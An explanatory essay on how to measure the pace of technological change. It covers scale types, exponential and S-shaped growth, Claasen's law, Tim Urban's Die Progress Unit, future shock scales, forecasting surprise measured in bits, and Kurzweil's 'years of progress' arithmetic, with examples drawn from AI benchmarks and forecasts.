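# Units and metrics for measuring the pace of technological change

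## What a measure of technological pace has to do

The pace of technological change is the speed at which a society's tools, machines and methods improve. Claims that it is rising date back to at least 1910, when the architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated". The best-known modern version is the law of accelerating returns, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that the rate of technological progress grows exponentially. Some economists argue the opposite, that inventors have already found the easy advances and each new one takes more work.

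Both camps need a way to measure the pace, but technology has no natural unit. There is no common scale for adding up a steam engine, a vaccine and a search engine. People therefore measure a proxy, something countable that stands in for progress, such as prices, patents or the speed of a chip. Even a person's astonishment can be a proxy, as in the writer Tim Urban's Die Progress Unit, the span of progress that would shock a time traveller to death.

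The usual proxies all have known faults. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an essay from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes several. Output per hour of work covers the whole economy, but it depends on prices, so a rise in demand can look like a rise in output. Energy use per person doesn't account for efficiency, so a driver who burns more fuel than a train passenger would count as more advanced even if the train arrived first. Patent counts give the microchip the same weight as inventions with no impact, and they go up when companies start patenting defensively. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor measure of progress in cars. The proxies also give different results. When the essay appeared, in the early 2010s, computing power was growing exponentially, patents much more slowly, and economic growth was sluggish.

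### Level, pace and acceleration

The level of a technology is how advanced it is at a given moment. Its pace is how fast the level changes, and acceleration is a change in the pace. For a car, the level would be its position and the pace would be its speed.

People can easily mistake a high level of technology for a high pace of change. A shop full of clever devices shows that technology has come far, but it is almost no evidence of how fast technology is advancing now. Memory makes the mistake more likely. As ITIF points out, the computer mouse and the audio cassette were exciting in the 1960s, but they no longer feel new, while this year's products still do.

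Two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether progress is accelerating, without either being wrong, if one measures gains in units and the other in percentages. Suppose the best battery stores 100 units of energy in one year and 110, 120 and 130 in the next three. The pace is steady at 10 units a year, but it is slowing in percentage terms. Now suppose the figures are 100, 110, 121 and 133. The yearly gain rises from 10 units to 11 and then 12, so progress is accelerating in units, but each gain is about 10 percent, so the pace is steady in percentage terms.

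### Which comparisons a scale supports

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* classifies scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts, it distinguishes three kinds.

| Scale | Example | Change that loses no information | Strongest claim it supports |
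|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, ranked 1 to 10 | Any change that keeps the order | "More advanced than before" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | "Improving twice as fast as before" |
| Ratio | Length, weight, duration | Multiply by a positive constant | "Twice as advanced", "growing 10% a year" |

An ordinal scale cannot measure pace because it records only order, not the size of the gaps between ranks. If three generations of a machine rank 1, 2 and 3, they could equally be labelled 1, 2 and 100, which would make progress appear to accelerate sharply, or 1, 99 and 100, which would make it appear to have nearly stopped.

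An interval scale is enough to show that one change was twice as fast as another. Water that warms from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius in one minute and from 40 to 50 in the next warmed twice as fast in the first minute. The gains are 36 and 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, so the ratio is still two. Percentage changes, however, depend on the scale. The first minute's gain is 100 percent in Celsius and 53 percent in Fahrenheit, because zero is at a different arbitrary point on each scale. Growth rates and doubling times therefore need a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Stevens used time as his example, noting that one period can be twice as long as another even though one date cannot be twice another.

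The distinction matters for current measures of artificial intelligence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of data from the evaluation group METR, measures how hard tasks are for AI on an interval scale, meaning that the zero and the unit are arbitrary. METR converts ability into human working time. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time; for GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes. Minutes have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a horizon has doubled. The conversion does not establish whether going from 4 minutes to 8 is as large an improvement as going from 4 hours to 8.

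Even the claim that two intervals are equal can depend on a choice of standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* attributes this point about thermometers to the physicist Ernst Mach. Different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the rates are not proportional to each other. Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until someone picked a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that quantities have a structure of their own, which better instruments track more closely. They have a good case for temperature, since physics eventually supplied an absolute scale. No theory has done the same for technology, so Mach's position is hard to avoid there.

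Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to software that uses the types to restrict which analyses a person may run. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data is improper but often fruitful. The scheme works better as a check on claims than as a rule for choosing statistics. If switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes whether a claim is true, the claim describes the scale rather than the temperature.

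### Growth curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10 percent a year reaches 110, 121 and 133 after one, two and three years, and it doubles in about 7.3 years. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the continuous growth rate, here 0.693 / 0.0953, so it is the same from any starting point.

A logarithmic plot gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The famous example is Moore's law. According to Physics World, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would rise exponentially, and later put the doubling time at roughly two years; growth has been slower since the mid-2010s. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore noted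 that people came to use his name for almost any semiconductor industry trend that looks straight on such a plot, and then for nearly any exponential change in technology.

Superexponential growth is growth at a rising percentage rate, so its line on a logarithmic plot bends upwards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, going from 100 to 110, 132 and then 172. Such growth need not become infinite in a finite time. If this pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) reports a real case. Computing performance per unit of price doubled every 7 years before the transistor, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and every year from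 1985, which are growth rates of about 10, 35 and 100 percent a year.

S-shaped growth starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose 1 household in 65 owns a device, and the odds of owning one double every year. The share of owners in successive years is 1.5, 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89 percent. The share nearly doubles each year at first, and nobody looking only at those years could tell it from an exponential. The gains are largest around 50 percent, the inflection point, and shrink after that. This symmetrical curve is called the logistic curve. Forecasters also use the Gompertz curve, which has an earlier inflection point, at about 37 percent of its ceiling.

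Researchers disagree about which curve technological progress follows. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) found that forecasters use S-curves more than any other growth curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), however, cites many studies in which performance improves exponentially over the long run, and treats S-curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential. Part of the disagreement comes from tracking different things. The performance of a single product generation levels off, while the record performance of a whole field grows exponentially as each new generation takes over from the last.

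The data are often insufficient to show which growth curve a technology is following. METR fitted an exponential to AI time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and placed its inflection point in June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's curve. But Ge and colleagues computed the error on the horizon itself, so the longest and most recent horizons dominate the result. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the same proportional error equal weight for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either shape. In August 2026 Ord still described recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster, which makes an inflection in mid-2025 look less likely.

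### How a change of scale creates or removes acceleration

Take a chip with 1,024 transistors and double the count every two years. The logarithms below are to base 2, so they count doublings.

| Year | Transistors | Logarithm | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 | 4.32 |
| 40 | about 1 billion | 30 | 4.91 |
| 60 | about 1 trillion | 40 | 5.32 |

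All the columns describe the same chips and rank them in the same order, but they show different paces of change. The count accelerates sharply. Its logarithm gains 10 every twenty years, a constant pace. The logarithm of the logarithm gains 1.00, then 0.58, then 0.42, so anyone who took it for the level of technology would conclude that progress was slowing toward a stop.

Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and Ord notes that papers often describe chess AI as improving only linearly, in contrast to other fields. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. By the usual convention, a gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains a steady 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. Its progress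 is linear in points and exponential in odds, and neither description is clearly more natural.

Some facts do survive a change of metric. If a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date (a singularity in the mathematical sense), its logarithm does so at the same date. Taking logarithms can, however, remove superexponential growth. An infinity can also be an artefact of the metric. A machine that fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000 has a reliability of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. If it stops failing, the average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, and warns that AI time horizons could behave in much the same way.

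### Claasen's law

If we can choose the scale, one might measure progress by the benefit people feel. Theo Claasen, a technology chief at Philips Semiconductors, proposed in the late 1990s that usefulness is the logarithm of technology. Under Claasen's law, exponential progress in chips produces a linear increase in usefulness, because each doubling adds the same amount.

*How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, compares progress in transport and information technology. Transport took centuries to improve by a factor of about a thousand. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aeroplane in a minute. Information technology improved by as much in ten to fifteen years, and people absorbed the change without much confusion. The article suggests that this was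 because they experienced it as steady progress.

If that is right, it counts against predictions of runaway change. The technologist Chris Swan argued in a blog post, *Classen's law* (Swan, 2009), that for usefulness to grow exponentially, technology would have to grow as an exponential of an exponential. Even Moore's law had proved hard to keep up, so Swan did not believe in a singularity, in the sense of a break in history driven by technology. Another blogger, Sean Park, replied that he was not sure even about a standard illustration of the law, that a modern Ford Mondeo is hardly more useful than a Model T for getting from A to B, because how one gets there matters too.

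The law also makes the amount of memory needed to double a computer's usefulness depend on the unit of measurement, which its illustrations tend to obscure. Measured in megabytes, a computer with 128 megabytes of memory has a usefulness of 7, since 128 is 2 to the power 7, and doubling its usefulness takes 2 to the power 14 megabytes, or 16 gigabytes. Measured in kilobytes, the same memory has a usefulness of 17, and doubling that takes 16 terabytes, a thousand times as much. The logarithm turns a ratio scale into an interval scale, so it is meaningful to say that two upgrades added equal amounts of usefulness, but not that an upgrade made a computer twice as useful.

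More seriously, nobody has measured usefulness independently and found that it follows a logarithm. The nearest precedent is Fechner's law of 1860, which says that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustav Fechner derived it by assuming that every just noticeable difference is an equal step of sensation, and scientists argued about that assumption for nearly a century. Claasen's law does not have even a just noticeable difference to build on. A logarithm also cannot represent thresholds, and ITIF observes that extra processing power may add little value at some points and an enormous amount at others. I would treat the law as a useful reminder that the benefit may follow a different curve from the technology, not as a finding about which curve. The question is still open for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)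 allows that exponential growth in effective computing power may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

### Four questions for any measure

The history of small arms is a good test case for measures of technological pace. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) looked at arrows, bolts, balls and bullets over ten centuries. Projectile energy followed no exponential or superexponential trend, but a composite measure of several attributes of each weapon rose superexponentially for about 800 years.

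1. What is counted? Energy and the composite are both reasonable proxies for how good a weapon is, and they give different histories.
2. On what scale? "Superexponential" is a claim about percentages, so it needs a true zero, and it may vanish if one takes the logarithm of the composite.
3. Who chose the data? Somebody decided which weapons and which attributes belonged in the series, and a person who expects a trend may choose differently from one who doubts it.
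4. What result would have counted against it? The researchers set out to find both the formula for the composite and the curve that it follows. With that much freedom, a smooth trend in the old data is weak evidence. Weapons that played no part in choosing the formula would be a real test, because they could fall off the curve.

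## Astonishment as a unit: the Die Progress Unit and future shock levels

Anyone who builds a composite index, like the one for small arms, has to decide which attributes to include and how to combine them. Tim Urban's Die Progress Unit replaces both decisions with how one person would react to everything at once. Urban introduced the unit in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), a long post on his illustrated blog, Wait But Why.

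### The time traveller

Urban's thought experiment takes a man from 1750, when transport depended on horses and a cannon was the fastest way to send a signal over a distance, and walks him around the world of 2015. He sees cars, watches a match taking place a thousand miles away, and holds a phone that shows his location on a map. Urban thinks the man might actually die of shock.

Suppose the man from 1750 survives, goes home and repeats the experiment by going back about the same distance, to 1500, and bringing somebody forward to 1750. This visitor learns some startling physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but daily life is familiar enough that he survives. To find someone who would die of shock, the man from 1750 has to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, and show a hunter-gatherer the cities, church towers and ocean-going ships of his own day. If the hunter-gatherer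 then tries the experiment, going back another 12,000 years isn't enough, because so little changed in that time. He needs someone from over 100,000 years earlier, to whom fire and language are new.

The Die Progress Unit (DPU) for a person living in year *t* is the smallest number of years *d* such that the shock of seeing the world in year *t + d* would kill them. A shorter DPU means a faster pace of change. Urban estimates the DPU at over 100,000 years for early hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after the invention of farming, and a couple of hundred years since the Industrial Revolution. He presents this pattern as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

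Urban's stories do not quite fit his definition, because he never looks for the *smallest* fatal interval. A man from 1750 might also have died in 1950, on seeing airliners, television and film of an atomic explosion, which would make his DPU 200 years or less. The hunter-gatherer might have died on seeing imperial Rome. The figure for the earliest period errs in the other direction, because "over 100,000" years is only a minimum.

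### When the next unit would arrive

Urban's dates put the second DPU at 13,750 years (12,000 BC to 1750) and the third at 265 years (1750 to 2015). If the first lasted 100,000 years, the DPU shrank by a factor of about 7 and then by a factor of about 52.

If the unit shrinks by a factor of 7 again, the next one lasts 36 years, and a visitor from 2015 would die of shock in 2051. If it shrinks by a factor of 52 again, the next one lasts 5 years and ended in 2020, but it is hard to believe that what was new by then would have killed a visitor from 2015. One could also argue that the factor itself is growing, since it rose about sevenfold between the two steps. Another such rise would make the next unit last less than nine months.

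Small changes to the inputs also matter. The second row below uses Urban's rounded figures. The third starts 400,000 years before the hunter-gatherer, which is closer to when archaeologists find people regularly using fire.

| Three units, in years | Next unit if the first factor repeats | Next unit if the second factor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000; 13,750; 265 | 36 years | 5 years |
| 100,000; 12,000; 200 | 24 years | 3 years |
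| 400,000; 13,750; 265 | 9 years | 5 years |

Any constant factor above 1 also implies a singularity in the mathematical sense. If each unit is *r* times shorter than the one before, all the units after 2015 last a total of 265/*r* + 265/*r*² + ... = 265/(*r* − 1) years. For a factor of 7.27, that is 42 years, so infinitely many fatal shocks would occur before about 2057. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the factor stays constant, and three guessed intervals are very weak evidence for that.

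### Does it measure anything?

The DPU resembles Fechner's just noticeable difference, but it is based on the largest shock a person could bear rather than the smallest change a person could detect. It is also harder to measure, because psychologists can find a just noticeable difference in a laboratory, while no one has observed a death caused by the shock of progress.

The closest thing to a test took place in California in 1911, when Ishi, the last survivor of the Yahi, a hunter-gatherer people, walked out of the hills near Oroville. Anthropologists took him to live in a museum in San Francisco, where he worked, got used to the city and died of tuberculosis in 1916. The test was imperfect because he had spent his life hiding from settlers, knew some of their tools and had watched their trains from a distance. Still, his upbringing was much closer to that of Urban's hunter-gatherer than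 to that of the man from 1750, and he survived seeing streetcars and electric light.

According to the anthropologists, the size of the crowds astonished Ishi most. This complicates the use of astonishment as a unit of *technological* progress. When Urban retold the story in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he also attributed the hunter-gatherer's shock to never having seen a large group of people in one place. Farming made such crowds possible, so technology is partly responsible, but the shock itself comes from how people live together. The talk's other traveller, George Washington, presents the same problem. A Virginia slaveholder brought to 2015 would have encountered a Black president as well as a smartphone, and no one can say which would have caused the fatal shock.

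Choosing Washington raises a further difficulty because people react differently to the same news. In the talk, Urban has Washington fetch Leonardo da Vinci from about 1500 and doubts that Leonardo would die. But Leonardo drew flying machines for pleasure. A devout villager from the same year, told in 1750 that the Earth goes round the Sun and that half of Europe has left the Pope's church, might have taken it much worse. A fair series would need the same sort of person at every date, or a sample of people and the share who die.

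The result also depends on who imagines the traveler's reaction. Readers in 2015 knew the smartphone well and had only a vague idea of how 1750 differed from 1500, so the recent changes were bound to look bigger. Habituation also affects the result, because people who live through a change get used to it and underrate it. The time machine corrects for this in the traveler by skipping the years in which he would have adapted, but it doesn't correct for it in the narrator, who has adapted to everything up to the present and has to guess what it would be like not to have.

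Even so, the DPU captures a breadth of change that the more respectable measures miss. A transistor count leaves out medicine, and a series on vehicle speeds leaves out the telephone. The traveller sees all of it together, including how the parts combine, and gives it roughly the weight it has in a human life. If inventors improved chips a thousandfold and nothing else changed, transistor counts would rise sharply, but the traveller would not be impressed. The idea is worth keeping as a reminder to look at breadth, though its figures deserve less weight. Knowledge at Wharton described Urban's use of the unit as partly tongue-in-cheek, and Urban may not have meant anyone to divide one figure by another.

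### Travellers who find a slowdown

Economists have used the same device over shorter periods and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon compares American homes of 1870, 1940 and the present. The typical household of 1870 had no electricity, running water or indoor toilet. Someone, usually a woman, carried water in and waste out, fed the stove with wood or coal, and lit the rooms with candles or oil lamps. By 1940 most city homes had electric light, piped water and a flush toilet, and many had a refrigerator, a telephone and a car. A visitor from 1870 would hardly know how to use a 1940 home, but a visitor from 1940 could cook dinner in a kitchen today, even without understanding what the microwave oven was for.

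Paul Krugman, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, imagined the trip backward in time. He argued that a present-day American in a 1940s apartment would miss the internet and the television but find the place basically functional. City dwellers in 1940 were horrified when they saw 1870-style homes, which still existed in the rural South.

The two gaps are nearly the same length, 70 years and about 76, but the later one produces the smaller shock. If the pace of change were rising, the later gap should produce the larger shock. Urban's story cannot test this because it crosses both periods in one jump. The man from 1750 dies in 2015 whether most of the change came before or after 1940.

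The obvious objection is that Gordon and Krugman's result depends on the rooms they chose. In a hospital, antibiotics, organ transplants and body scanners would all be new to a visitor from 1940, and so would a phone that answers questions aloud, wherever they saw it. Gordon does not deny that communication and entertainment kept changing quickly after 1970, and the wider case for a slowdown rests on productivity figures as well as household technology.

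Krugman's version also differs slightly from Urban's in that it measures what people would hate to lose rather than what would amaze them. Gordon used to ask audiences to give up either every invention of the previous ten years or running water and indoor toilets, and people kept the water and toilets. A smartphone is surely more astonishing than a toilet, so histories based on amazement and on need can disagree about which period changed most, and both can be right.

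### Future shock as a condition and as a scale

The idea that change can injure people is older than Urban's post. Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article and made it famous with his book *Future Shock* (1970). He modelled it on culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in a foreign country. People suffer future shock when their own society changes faster than they can adapt, and unlike travellers, they can't return to the society they knew.

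Toffler also used a unit, the lifetime. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent some 650 of these in caves and had writing for only the last 70. Print reached large numbers of people only in the last six, and electric motors were used only in the last two. Toffler looks at how much changed within a fixed span of time, whereas Urban measures how long a fixed amount of change took. A fixed span is easier to defend because it doesn't require guessing at a threshold, but the result still depends on which inventions Toffler thought worth listing.

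Toffler drew on a questionnaire by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe as evidence that change harms people. It assigns points to life events, such as 100 for the death of a spouse, 73 for a divorce and 50 for a wedding, and people with high totals tended to fall ill more often. The questionnaire is a real, repeatable measure of strain, but the events are personal, so it offers little support for the claim that new technology makes people ill.

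In 1999 the transhumanist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, later prominent in AI safety, turned Toffler's phrase "future shock" into a scale. A person's future shock level depends on the most extreme technology they can contemplate without awe, fear or blind enthusiasm.

| Level | Ideas a person takes calmly | Who is typically there, in Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
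| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Early adopters, programmers |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, copying a mind into a computer | Transhumanists |
| SL4 | The singularity, in the sense of a total break with life as people know it | People who expect and want that break |

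Yudkowsky meant the scale as advice on conversation. Someone who still finds virtual reality unsettling may be ready to hear about medical immortality, one level up, but talk of uploading minds will only frighten them. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, added as a self-test that people have probably found their level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. It also remarked that careful wording can move people up the scale, which may help with persuasion but is a flaw in a measuring instrument.

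The levels are ordinal, and Yudkowsky could have inserted another between any two of them. They also describe people, while the DPU is supposed to describe history. One could use them to measure pace by timing how long ideas take to drop to a lower level. Virtual reality, for instance, was an SL1 idea in 1999 and is now sold in ordinary electronics shops. Nobody seems to have kept a record of these times.

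Readers often took the scale for a ranking of who is right. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scale was only ever about which ideas a person is comfortable with. The commenter, a former believer in the singularity, could discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. The commenter added that those who think a higher level is more correct are mostly at the higher levels themselves.

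A more recent ordinal scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, ranks the technologies themselves by their impact on society. It goes up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports where a standing panel expected AI to rank by 2040. Experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Averages of ordinal ranks are doubtful, so a safer measure is the share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely, which rose from 38 to 53 percent.

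### Surprise in bits

Astonishment can be measured if people record beforehand how likely they think an event is. If a forecaster gave an event a probability *p* and it happened, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. An event given a 50 percent chance carries 1 bit, one given 25 percent carries 2, and one given 5 percent carries 4.3, slightly more than four heads in a row from a fair coin. An event the forecaster was certain of carries none, so the scale has a true zero. The surprises of independent events can be added together.

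A large surprise does not prove that the forecaster was wrong. If someone correctly gives a 5 percent chance to each of many different events, about one in twenty will happen, and each of those will produce 4.3 bits of surprise. But a run of surprises in one direction suggests a mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute found such a run for AI. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the questions, 38 had known answers when the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions on long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical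 Olympiad, a standard AI reached in July 2025. The table converts the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Surprise | Superforecasters | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |

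The average is 2.2 bits for the experts and 3.7 for the superforecasters. Adding the superforecasters' four results to get 15 bits of astonishment would be a mistake, because the results are not independent. Anyone who underrated language models in 2022 was likely to miss on all four.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and on climate technology both made the opposite mistake, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. A technology that stalls can therefore be as surprising as one that advances quickly. Bits measure how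 far events depart from expectations but not in which direction, so any report of surprise has to state the direction as well.

Forecasters have fairly consistently underestimated AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which scores landed far into the upper tail of what superforecasters and AI experts had thought likely. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, used a logarithmic score, the same rule that underlies bits. Forecasters in that contest also underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated two inputs to AI progress, computing power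 and the number of research papers.

AI has repeatedly progressed faster than the institute's newer panel forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33 percent means five, and earlier models had together already solved three. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

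People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too high on one coding benchmark (88 percent against 80.9) and far too low on a cybersecurity one (62 against 82). Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

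The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which amounts to 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7 bits of surprise respectively. The average is about 1 bit, the same score a person would get by answering 50 percent every time.

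The same year's progress can shock one group and roughly match what another expected. Surprise alone is poor evidence that progress is accelerating, because people who update their expectations slowly could be just as surprised by a steady pace. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows how both causes can operate together. Todd had forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. Part of the error was about pace. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and had placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The rest was about scale. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step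 as going from 10 to 20, but Todd had not appreciated this and had expected a rise from 10 to something closer to 12.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so the surprise was 3.8 bits.

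A few forecasters have overestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

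## Years of progress at a reference rate

When Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at 65 percent of the predicted pace, they compared two amounts of progress without giving either an absolute size. A similar comparison can define a unit of progress. One unit is the progress that a year at the pace of a chosen reference date would bring. If the pace at time *t* is *r(t)* times the reference pace, the progress between two dates is the integral of *r(t)* between them. For example, a decade at three times the reference pace counts as 30 years of progress.

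### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contains the most famous use of the unit, a forecast that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate, rather than 100. Kurzweil assumed that the rate doubles every decade. With 2000 as the reference date, *r(t)* = 2^((*t* − 2000)/10), so the pace in 2100 is 2^10, or 1,024, times the pace in 2000.

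The total depends on how one treats the rise in the rate within each decade. Using the rate at the end of each decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years, while using the rate at the start gives 10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the correct total is the integral, (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,760 years.

| Rate credited to each decade | 21st century | 20th century | Calendar years after 2000 to make 100 years of progress |
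|---|---|---|---|
| Final rate | 20,460 years | 20.0 years | 25 |
| Continuous integration | 14,760 years | 14.4 years | 30 |
| Starting rate | 10,230 years | 10.0 years | 34 |

Kurzweil evidently used the final rate. In the essay, a century of progress takes 25 calendar years, as in the first row, and *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) equates the whole 20th century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Final rates overstate progress in both centuries by 39 percent, so the ratio between them is 1,024 in every row. This ratio is the source of the claim that this century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the last.

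Some of the other figures fit less well. The 2001 essay put the 20th century's progress at 25 years rather than 20, and Kurzweil's 2020 selection of essays contains both numbers. Slower doubling in the past, averaging about 18 years, would explain the 25, and Kurzweil does say that the acceleration is accelerating. The 2006 article also gives 14 years for the next "20 years" of progress and only seven for the 20 after that. Calculating from final rates gives 10 and 5 years, and integrating gives 12.5 and 6.6.

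The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, took "14, then seven" years as the start of an endless halving. After fifteen steps, about 27 years on, change equal to that of the whole 20th century would take eight hours, which Bess calls absurd. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive batches of 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 calendar years, so only the first step is close to a halving. In 2027 the pace would be 6.5 times that of 2000, and progress equal to that of the 20th century would take about three years.

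The unit is also easy to misquote. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2005 talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 10,000 years". Kurzweil's arithmetic gives 10,000 years *at today's rate*, which is much more. If the rate had always doubled every decade, the last 10,000 years would amount to only about 14 years of progress at today's rate.

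### What the 20,000 years rest on

The choice of crediting rule matters much less than the doubling time. The next table integrates continuously and changes only that.

| Doubling time of the pace | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 12 years | 66,800 years |
| 10 years | 14 years | 14,760 years |
| 15 years | 21 years | 2,180 years |
| 20 years | 28 years | 890 years |
| 50 years | 54 years | 216 years |

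Someone who thought the pace of progress doubled every 20 years would describe the past century in nearly the same terms as Kurzweil but expect about a seventeenth as much progress from this one. Kurzweil based his doubling time of ten years on how long paradigm shifts seem to last, and distinguishing it from a doubling time of fifteen years would require a very good historical record.

*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a doubling time of ten years cannot be right. It would mean growth of about 7 percent a year, and as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling was much slower in prehistory, but the objection still applies to the 20th century. The rule that equates the century's progress with 20 years at the reference rate also puts half of that progress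 in the 1990s. The web and the mobile phone would have to count for as much progress as antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power, the transistor and everything else from 1900 to 1990.

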